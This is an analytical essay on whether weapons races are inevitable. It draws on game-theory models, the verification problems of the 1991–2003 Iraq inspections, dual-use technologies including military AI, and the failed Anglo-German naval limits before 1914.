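# Are weapons races inevitable? The claim tested against the history of arms control

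## What it means to call a weapons race inevitable

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds weapons in response to the other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ran several races at once, over bombs, missiles and defences against missiles. Governments have tried to slow or end such races through arms control, meaning agreements between rivals that limit weapons or their testing, deployment or use. People have often thought these attempts pointless because they believed the inevitability claim, which is that competition will drive rivals to build a weapon whatever any of them does to prevent it.

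In the winter of 1949–50, American officials were arguing over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, which they called "the super". *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes the case for a crash programme from a history of the dispute: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Whoever wrote that sentence more or less assumed that the Soviets would get the bomb, and that the only open question was who would get it first.

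Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the US military, made much the same argument about military AI in March 2026. Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, reports that Karp would favour very heavy legal limits if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build such systems. He was sure they would, saying, "I don't think this is an opinion. I think this is a fact".

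### Four claims in one

People who call a race inevitable may mean any of four things:

1. The race will start whatever anyone does.
2. Rivals will not agree to limits.
3. Nobody can check whether rivals are keeping the limits.
4. The limits will not last.

Different evidence counts against each of these, and a person can hold one without the others.

Anyone who thinks that a race will start regardless has to explain cases in which rivals could have built a weapon and had real reason to want it, but held back. This is usually called restraint, a decision not to build, test, deploy or use a weapon that one could have, with or without a treaty. A government can show restraint alone or coordinate it tacitly with a rival. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) include unilateral action and tacit bargaining alongside formal negotiation as ways to calm a race, so rivals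 may be showing restraint even when they have no treaty.

For a signed limit to count as evidence against the idea that rivals will not agree, the parties must have been rivals when they signed, and at least one of them must have wanted what it gave up. A treaty between friends does not count, nor does a ban on a weapon that no general had asked for.

Whether compliance can be checked is harder to judge, because verification (judging whether the other side keeps an agreement) is never perfect and doesn't need to be. Governments fear breakout, in which a rival leaves or breaks a limit and builds the banned weapon before others can respond. Verification is good enough if it catches a significant violation in time for a response. A big secret programme that ran for years under a treaty is therefore evidence that weapons races are inevitable, while a violation that monitors caught early is evidence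 against that claim. Governments sometimes refuse inspectors even when a limit could be checked, because access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

Every arms limit ends eventually, so the claim that one will not last can't be tested unless it specifies a period. The relevant evidence is a limit that outlived a change of leaders, a crisis, or a new invention that made cheating more tempting. Jervis points out that even leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors, which is a good reason for pessimism. But an agreement that collapses after fifteen years may have lasted long enough for the rivals' quarrel to change.

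Writers easily shift between these positions. David Trachtenberg (2025), a former US deputy under secretary of defense for policy, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the opposed goals of the United States, Russia and China make meaningful arms control impossible. He also argues that Moscow has a long record of cheating. Both may be true, but a government can cheat only on an agreement it has joined. The cheating is therefore evidence about whether limits can be checked and whether they last, but poor evidence that rivals never sign.

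### Three games

Political scientists often model an arms race as a game between two players who each choose either to arm or to show restraint. This gives four outcomes, and the order in which each player ranks them matters most. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) sets out the rankings that define the standard games, three of which are relevant here.

| Game | Each side's ranking, from best to worst |
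|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Arm alone; both restrain; both arm; restrain alone |
| Stag hunt | Both restrain; arm alone; both arm; restrain alone |
| Deadlock | Arm alone; both arm; both restrain; restrain alone |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. In the arms version, each government does better by arming, whether or not its rival arms. Two sensible governments that play once will therefore both arm, and both will like the result less than mutual restraint. Most people seem to have this picture in mind when they call a race inevitable.

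The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag, and if all stay at their posts, all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the rest get nothing. Each hunter prefers the shared stag to any other outcome and has no wish to exploit the others, so his only reason to desert is the suspicion that someone else is about to.

How much suspicion it takes to make a government arm depends on how bad it would be to restrain alone. If mutual restraint has a payoff of 4, arming alone 3, mutual arming 1 and restraining alone 0, a government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at p expects 4p if it restrains and 3p + (1 − p) if it arms. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff when p is above one half. If restraining alone is a disaster, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The government still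 likes mutual restraint best, but it now needs to be almost certain that its rival will show restraint before it will do the same.

Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited drives such situations more than anything else does, and he uses it to explain the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, and its advocates disagreed.

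In deadlock, both sides prefer an arms race to mutual limits, so no agreement can leave both better off, and clever diplomacy or good inspectors won't help. Oye reserves the word "inevitable" for this case. Even one government with that preference is enough to rule out a bargain that benefits both.

Deadlock alone makes racing unavoidable. The prisoner's dilemma does so if the players meet only once, or act as if they will, and the stag hunt does so only when trust falls below the threshold.

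Karp and Trachtenberg both conclude that America should build weapons, but they describe different games. Karp's stated preference fits a stag hunt: he would accept heavy limits if rivals held back, but he is certain that they won't. Trachtenberg describes a deadlock, in which Russia and China arm because they want to overturn an order that the United States wants to keep. The difference matters because good evidence of Chinese restraint ought to change Karp's mind, whereas Trachtenberg would want to see a change in China's aims.

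Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why a shared interest failed. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* holds that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts to which scholars apply them. That is a fair point for the pessimists, but deadlock is hard to identify from outside because a state that arms out of ambition looks much like one that arms out of fear. Opposed aims don't prove deadlock either, since two governments can disagree about nearly everything and still both prefer to be without a particular expensive or dangerous weapon.

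The psychologist S. Plous tried to find out what the superpowers preferred. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) drew on a survey of the US Senate and on people standing in for the Soviet elite. For *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993), he asked members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted. He concluded that the race had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War but had since become what he called a perceptual dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides have the preferences of a stag hunt, liking mutual reductions best and disarming alone least, but each believes that the other would most like to arm alone. The evidence is thin, since stand-ins and foreign legislators can only guess at what the Politburo wanted. Still, the possibility is serious, because two such governments would race just as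 hard as two in a real prisoner's dilemma.

### What repetition changes, and what secrecy takes away

Rival governments set military budgets every year, so each can respond to what the other did the year before. This repetition can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that each side can detect the other's cheating soon enough.

Suppose that in each round, each side gets 3 points if both restrain and 1 if both arm. If only one side arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one, so that a δ of 0.9 makes a gain next round worth nine-tenths of the same gain now. Each side restrains until it discovers that the other has armed, then arms for good.

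A government that keeps the bargain collects 3 in every round, and the whole stream is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A government that cheats, and whose cheating goes unseen for n rounds, collects 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. That stream is worth

[4(1 − δ^n) + δ^n] / (1 − δ) = (4 − 3δ^n) / (1 − δ).

Keeping the bargain is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^n, which comes down to

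δ^n ≥ 1/3.

With the same payoffs, the discount factor δ needed for compliance depends on how quickly cheating is detected. If detection takes one round, δ has to be at least 0.33, so even a quite short-sighted government will comply. If it takes five rounds, δ has to be at least 0.80.

If the weapon is instead close to decisive, so that arming alone yields 10, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 10 − 9δ^n, or δ^n ≥ 7/9. With five hidden rounds, δ has to be at least 0.95, so politicians would have to be very patient. With detection after one round, the minimum falls to 0.78, slightly below what the milder weapon required with five hidden rounds. Quick detection can therefore offset much of the temptation to arm, at least on these numbers.

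Even when the sum shows that restraint can hold, it may not. If both sides arm every year, neither gains by stopping alone, so permanent racing is also stable. Oye adds several practical difficulties. Leaders in their last term may care less about the future. The two sides may disagree about what counts as a violation. Arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own, which makes it hard to reward good behaviour. An old logical worry is that if everyone knows which round is the last, each side gains by cheating in that round, and so in the one before, and so on back to the start. Oye gives this little weight for international politics because governments don't generally know when the last round will come.

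A more serious difficulty is that the sum assumes the same payoffs in every round. Oye considers this assumption restrictive and gives surprise attack as an example of a move that changes the payoffs in all later rounds. If one side could win outright by arming for a few rounds while the other did not, the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would no longer hold the bargain together. This is probably the best place to start a defense of the inevitability claim within a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, describes the opposite approach of splitting one large bargain into many small ones so that no single act of cheating gains much.

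### How the claim can make itself true

Jervis's article is best known for its account of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A country that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid its neighbours' coasts, whatever it intends. The neighbours respond, and their response seems to confirm that the country needed the navy.

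A security dilemma gets worse when leaders don't realise they are in one. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation which thought the new NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis uses the exchange to show that a government sure its own arms are obviously defensive will treat a rival's alarm as proof of the rival's aggressive intent.

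A belief in inevitability feeds this process. If leaders on both sides are certain that the other will build, both build, and each can then cite the other's programme as proof that it was right. In the missile gap of the late 1950s, one side did this largely by itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* recounts how American experts, convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, pushed for a sprint to catch up. The sprint brought the missile age forward for everybody, though a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four such missiles, against about forty American ones.

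The belief also keeps people from proposing limits. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered three possibilities: Britain might build a line to Seistan while Russia did nothing, Russia might build while Britain did nothing, or both might build, leaving Britain no better off after spending a good deal of money. He concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither country might build, which was the one outcome that would have cost nothing and that an agreement could have aimed at.

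Other leaders name a condition for stopping but build in the meantime. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy. The condition may have been sincere, but a rival would still have had to plan against the work. The claim that a race is inevitable can also discourage restraint at home. Fortune (2026) describes a Palantir manifesto that argued American companies should not yield to protesters because AI weapons would certainly be built abroad.

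Suspicion can still be justified. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their ideas about how the First World War had begun. They tried to avoid a needless spiral of hostility, but Hitler was a real aggressor. A government that sees the security dilemma everywhere will sometimes mistake a deadlock for a stag hunt, and that mistake can do more harm than building an unnecessary railway.

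### What history can test

A weapons race that began because everyone expected it leaves much the same record as one that nobody could have stopped. The fact that rivals raced is therefore weak evidence that the race was inevitable. Cases in which somebody tried to prevent or limit a race, or in which no race occurred, are more informative.

One good case of that kind refutes the claim that races always happen, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that they usually happen, which is what a sensible pessimist would say. Estimating how often races happen requires a list of all the weapons that rivals might have raced to build, including forgotten ones, because the famous cases are not a random sample.

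The number of successful treaties may be a poor measure of whether treaties restrain governments. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily get a treaty with Britain or France, for example, but has no use for one. Similarly, governments may mostly sign away weapons they have already lost interest in. If so, we would expect a long record of well-kept treaties even if no treaty had ever restrained anybody. This is a selection problem, because the cases with treaties differ from those without in ways that affect the result. It weakens the argument that treaties stop races more than it supports the argument that races are unstoppable, since a race that ends when two governments lose interest in the weapon has still ended.

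A second, opposite bias is that people remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties more readily than weapons that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay published by Verfassungsblog, the AI-governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that this leads people to underestimate how often restraint has happened. He says he has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that were delayed, held back or abandoned, many of which need much more analysis.

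The list is an odd mix. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Costs and worries about risk ended work on the nuclear-powered aircraft. Japan's shoguns kept a ban on firearms for 250 years. But the list also includes French hovertrains and the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. Those two cases may be evidence about technology in general, but they have little to do with rivals who fear each other.

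One objection is that many of these technologies were simply unattractive. Restraint isn't needed to explain why no army bought a bomb too big for any target, or why nuclear-powered aircraft lost out to conventional ones. Maas partly agrees. He writes that in some of his cases the people in charge thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that in others the cause was political instability or bureaucratic infighting. He sees real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". That is far fewer than the headline figure of about 160, though it would be enough to show that "always" is wrong. He is also cautious about AI, because he finds that several conditions that helped past restraint, such as a long wait before any profitable use, are weaker or missing there.

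The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases that withstand the objection that the abandoned technology was unattractive. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that someone had a large incentive to pursue but didn't. It estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, would be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These cases withstand the objection better than a ten-gigaton bomb does. But none of them is a weapons race, and a country that forgoes geoengineering doesn't usually expect a neighbour to conquer it as a result.

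Maas's best reply is that people readily assume an abandoned technology probably never would have worked, and that governments would have raced for it if they had seen a chance. Sometimes that is correct. But applied as a rule, this assumption makes the inevitability claim impossible to refute, because people can count every weapon that rivals built as confirmation and dismiss every weapon they didn't build as not worth having. Testing the claim requires evidence of how much people wanted the weapon before they gave it up, such as money already voted, prototypes already tested and opposition from officers.

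## Why inspections are hard to agree: Iraq, 1991–2003

Rivals can sustain an agreement if each can quickly detect the other's cheating. The obvious way for a government to prove that it is complying is to admit the other side's inspectors, who cost very little compared with weapons. Yet most governments continue to arm without agreed limits. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 per cent of its economic output.

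In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections are hard to agree because inspectors can see more than they need to check compliance. An inspector who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn what other weapons are there and how best to attack them. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. It is probably the best scholarly argument for pessimism about arms control, because it can apply even when both governments would gain from a deal.

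### A model of the bargain

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states in a dispute. The arming state could build a new weapon, and the monitoring state could respond with something costly, such as sanctions, a coup plot, an invasion or a build-up of its own. In each round, the monitoring state either takes one of these steps, which ends the game, or offers a settlement. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and then whether to work on the weapon in secret. If the work fails, the state can try again. If it succeeds, the state reveals the weapon, because it can't win concessions with a weapon nobody knows about.

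The model assumes that the arming state would try to build the weapon without a deal, since otherwise there would be nothing to negotiate. Building the weapon and responding to it both cost money, so both sides can gain if the arming state doesn't build it and the monitoring state rewards it with a better settlement. If the monitoring state catches the arming state cheating, it stops the reward.

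Such a deal can do without inspectors if unilateral monitoring, meaning spies, satellites and intercepted signals, is good enough. The exact condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where

- δ is again the weight given to the next round;
- λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a round of work that has not yet produced it;
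- k is the cost of one round of work;
- S is the surplus from a deal, or what the two sides together gain by keeping it instead of letting it collapse;
- G is the arming state's gain from having the weapon, compared with what it would get after being caught and punished.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat for one round. The left-hand side is the largest reward the monitoring state could offer, multiplied by the chance that the arming state will lose it. The arming state loses the reward if its work succeeds, because the weapon is then public, or if the work fails and the monitoring state notices.

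Suppose that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, k is 0.05 and S is 1. The condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ 0.09G − 0.05, so τ has to be at least about 0.16 if G is 3 and about 0.49 if G is 6. Doubling the value of the weapon roughly triples the detection rate the deal needs, so a more decisive weapon requires much better detection.

These are chances per round, and a state that cheats usually has to go undetected for many rounds. If the arming state kept working until it succeeded or was caught, the monitoring state would catch it first about 59 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 82 per cent at the higher one. The speed of the work also matters. If G stays at 3 but each round of work has a 0.2 chance of success, τ has to be at least 0.43. These numbers are invented and show only how the inequality behaves. In the full model, S and G depend on some of the same payoffs, so not every combination of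 the two is possible.

The same reasoning explains why some limits need closer watching than others. A state that has already come close to building a nuclear bomb needs more watching than one just starting out. A total ban needs more watching than a cap of a hundred bombs, because one secret bomb changes far more when a state is supposed to have none.

When unilateral monitoring falls short, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. They must see enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal (the security requirement). Sometimes the least access that would satisfy the monitoring state is more than the arming state can safely give, and then no deal is possible.

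If inspections carried no such danger, the two sides could always make a deal, however decisive the weapon. With perfect inspection, the monitoring state would see cheating at once and could respond as it would have done without a deal, so signing would leave it no worse off. On this account, a very tempting weapon makes a race inevitable only if inspection is also dangerous.

The danger that inspections pose to the inspected country depends on what inspectors must visit and what else is there. Plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that could be done at many military bases and looks much like ordinary explosives testing. A ban on making the material is therefore easier to inspect than a ban on building bombs from it. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided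 for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Easy access to those bases might also have given the United States targeting information, so Iran might have refused any deal that closed what critics could call a loophole.

In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both sides can arm and inspect each other. They also assume, more questionably, that some settlement always leaves both sides better off than a race, which all but rules out deadlock. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that rivals must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and he doubts that today's great powers are.

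### Iraq and the inspectors

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, and it had come very close to building a nuclear one. In the resolution that ended the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm, with the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that it did. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, explains that the burden of proof lay on Iraq, which had to declare everything it had. The Council would lift sanctions if Iraq complied and could turn to force if it didn't.

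Saddam Hussein seems to have expected the inspectors to make some visits, certify that the weapons were gone and leave, much as earlier IAEA inspectors had done (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010). But those earlier inspectors had missed a nuclear programme that cost billions of dollars, as the Washington Institute, a think tank, noted before the 2003 war. To avoid repeating that failure, the UN Security Council also demanded long-term monitoring in October 1991, which Iraq refused until November 1993. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, later reported that the regime had equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

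In the model's terms, Iraq was very hard to monitor from outside. G was large because both Saddam and Washington expected such weapons, especially nuclear ones, to transform Iraq's position. λ was high because Iraq kept its experts after the inspectors had dismantled the programmes. τ was low. American intelligence had missed the extent of the nuclear programme before the war, and for years afterwards Iraq hid parts of it along with most of its biological programme. Those secrets came out only because Saddam's son-in-law fled the country in 1995 after a family quarrel.

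Coe and Vaynman think that enough inspectors with enough access could have established whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group later searched the country thoroughly at modest cost, even during an insurgency. But Saddam could not safely allow a similar search while he was in power, because the United States was trying to remove him.

Saddam Hussein faced popular uprisings, coup plots and attempts on his life, and Washington was running a covert campaign to help his opponents at home. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to show them. His palaces were big enough to hide serious weapons work, but he lived in them, and a search would reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing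 Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so anyone who questioned its officers about hidden weapons might also learn how to kill him.

On captured tapes, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Iraq's conduct was consistent with this concern, since almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites where inspections could have threatened the regime.

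Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own security. *Disarming Iraq*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused him of having made a "charade" of disarmament from 1991 to 1998. The inference had some basis, because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes. According to The Foreign Service Journal, one of its favourite tactics was to delay inspectors for an hour or two while its people cleared out a site. But the inference left Iraq with almost no way to show that it had stopped. American intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. The lack of direct evidence didn't surprise anyone, because Iraq was so good at concealment.

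UNSCOM's inspections ended in 1998. Inspectors from a successor body entered Iraq in late 2002, and the United States invaded in March 2003. It soon became evident that there were no weapons of mass destruction, as Helfont (2023) recounts in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

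These findings partly contradict both optimists and pessimists. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003), which a Middle East research group published two months before the invasion, correctly argued that inspections had succeeded in containing Iraq. Outside pressure stopped a government that badly wanted these weapons from building them. But Saddam still hoped to start again, so the restraint might not have outlasted the pressure. The inspectors had also largely disarmed Iraq but could not convince other governments of this.

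### Other explanations for the obstruction

The best-known alternative is that Saddam was bluffing. On this view, he kept the inspectors unsure because he wanted Iran and his other enemies to think he might still have the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, a student-journal essay that draws on the FBI's interrogations of Saddam, defends a version of this view. The Iraq Survey Group also connected the weapons with deterrence. *Regime Strategic Intent* (CIA, 2004), the chapter on Saddam's aims in the group's report, has a section called "Desire . . . Dominance and Deterrence Through WMD".

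Coe and Vaynman reject the claim that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons, citing research in captured Iraqi records that they say found no evidence for it and ample evidence against it. The choice of sites where Iraq blocked inspectors also counts against a bluff, since a leader who only wanted to look armed could have blocked them anywhere. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Saddam also thought the United States must already know the state of his programmes. If so, he can hardly have expected to fool Washington, though he could still have hoped to fool Tehran. What prisoners said under interrogation may be unreliable, since they may well have preferred to present a disaster as a deliberate strategy.

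Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) offers a stronger explanation than fear of assassination. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to admit, but further admissions made the Council unlikely to lift sanctions, and continued denial kept them in place as well. The leaders also struggled to control the subordinates who were supposed to carry out their decisions. Unlike fear of assassination, this explains Iraq's early objection that permanent monitoring would mean permanent sanctions. It is also compatible with Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a deal depends on a reward for compliance. Saddam had no such reward to lose if he thought sanctions would stay whatever he did.

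American policy gave him some reason to think so. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*, a discussion among scholars, notes that the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998 made regime change official US policy. According to MERIP, no other member of the Security Council had such a policy. MERIP blamed the US policy for the Council's split over inspections and war.

This also makes it harder to say what better inspections could have achieved. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. Their conclusion depends on why the United States invaded, which scholars dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a "security school", which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a "hegemony school", which thinks it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance.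 If the hegemony school is right, the United States might have invaded even if Iraq had been fully transparent.

Iraq also differs from Coe and Vaynman's model, in which both sides know how dangerous inspections are to the arming state. They say that Washington largely failed to see how threatened Saddam felt. Iraq is good evidence that a government with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors. It is weaker evidence that no deal was possible, because an American government that had understood the problem could have kept its spies out of the UN's teams or stopped backing coups.

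### How common the problem is

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off among the great powers between the world wars, when navies accepted limits that spies could check but armies and air forces did not. They also find it in the Cold War, when the superpowers agreed to inspections of intermediate-range missiles only after redesigning the inspections to reveal less. Together with Iraq, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of global arming over the past two centuries, measured by inflation-adjusted military spending.

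That figure is the share of world military spending that went into three rivalries in which the trade-off sometimes hindered arms control. It doesn't measure what share of failed negotiations the trade-off explains, or how likely a new negotiation is to fail. Coe and Vaynman chose the rivalries for their variety, not at random, and measuring by spending gives most weight to the biggest spenders. Still, the trade-off appeared in such different rivalries that it is unlikely to be peculiar to Saddam's Iraq.

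Coe and Vaynman name three things that should ease the trade-off. The first is a third-party monitor, which inspects a state and tells its rival only whether the state has complied. In principle this removes the problem altogether. But UNSCOM was such a monitor, and the CIA reportedly used it to spy on Iraq, so a government might hesitate to trust the next one. The second is better sensors, which make inspectors less necessary. Governments made most of their arms control agreements in the later twentieth century, and Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellite images and intercepted communications were a large part of the reason. The third is an open society. Where a free press reports on military affairs and private firms own the relevant factories, rivals can learn a good deal without visiting, and inspectors who do visit will come across fewer secrets.

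Domestic politics can also affect the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman (2019) gave it a small role, arguing that hawks cause trouble for agreements mainly because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, give it a larger one. Early in the Cold War, they write, Soviet leaders disliked transparency partly because they thought it would make their own people doubt the authority of the Soviet system. By the mid-1980s the leadership had changed its mind about how much secrecy it needed. The trade-off may therefore depend partly on what leaders believe. Public pressure for more transparency than a deal requires may also sink the deal.

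### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Almost every technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of these technologies matter for arms control. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who come to look at one thing are likely to learn about many others.

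Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements on narrow points, some with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

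They use "dead zone" for the combination of being hard to tell apart and having many uses. The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Satellites gradually moved into the dead zone. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such bombs but did not provide for inspections. In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find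 a way for the Soviets to verify that.

Other scholars blame worsening US–Soviet relations, especially after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the first talks had stalled well before the invasion, and that in June of that year the two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were much easier to identify. This is a good reply for the first round of talks. For the later talks, they cite a 1984 report in which the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might disclose too much. This evidence is less persuasive, because a government that wanted to keep its own options in space would have had reason to say the same.

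The wider pattern also deserves some caution, because Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged how distinguishable and integrated each technology was, and only two cases fell into the easiest category. But they left out components such as microprocessors, which no treaty limits and which would have added support for their theory.

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone. Inspectors probably won't be able to tell military AI from civilian AI without examining its inner workings, and armies and companies will use it for so many things that governments are likely to refuse that access. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think states would do better to agree on how they use AI than on what they may build. Rivals can observe behaviour without seeing any code, but they can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

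## Battleships, 1898–1936

A battleship is much easier to recognise than military software. Nobody could mistake one for a merchant ship, and building one took years. Yet Britain and Germany failed to agree limits on battleships before the First World War, while Britain, the United States and Japan agreed them soon afterwards. The weapon was much the same in both races, so the difference must lie mostly in the governments and what they wanted.

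### Britain and Germany

In 1898 Britain had the largest navy in the world and relied on it to protect its food imports and its contact with its empire. That year Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, got a law through the Reichstag that committed Germany to building a battle fleet. A second law in 1900 roughly doubled the planned fleet. Tirpitz wanted a navy strong enough that Britain would lose too much by fighting it, so Britain would have to treat Germany with more respect.

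In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every other battleship with its ten heavy guns and turbine engines. Britain's long lead in older ships now counted for less, so Germany could compete on more equal terms. Dreadnoughts and the faster, more thinly armoured battle cruisers came to be called capital ships.

In 1909, many people in Britain became convinced that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published schedule by ordering guns and armour early. A hull on a slipway was hard to hide, so the worry was about stockpiled parts, which could shorten the time needed to finish a ship. Ministers had been arguing over whether to start four dreadnoughts or six, but crowds demanded eight, and Britain built eight. By 1912 Germany had fewer ships than the alarmists had predicted, so the scare looks much like the missile gap fifty years later.

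Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17 in the race of 1908–12, according to Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College. Germany's naval budget almost doubled and Britain's rose by more than 40 per cent. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany went to war on the Continent. The British would promise only that they would not join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and Germany went ahead with another naval increase.

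In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would skip five ships if Germany skipped the three it planned for 1913. The next year he twice offered to drop four British ships if Germany dropped two. He reckoned that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

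Churchill argued that a pause would not harm Germany's relative position, and a simple example supports him. The British Admiralty wanted a lead of at least 60 per cent, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). Britain would have exactly that lead with 32 ships to Germany's 20. If Britain then added four ships and Germany two, the lead would grow to about 64 per cent, but if neither built, it would stay at 60. However, a pause would also have kept Germany in second place, and the Kaiser and Tirpitz were building the fleet to change Germany's place in the world.

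Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, attributes the failure to these conflicting aims. British leaders wanted to remove the German naval threat, and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. That is close to deadlock, because Kaiser Wilhelm and Tirpitz seem to have preferred the race to any mutual limit. Wilhelm sent Churchill a polite message that a naval holiday would be possible only between allies. In February 1914 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he knew of the offer only from the newspapers, and that Germany would reject it even if Britain made it formally.

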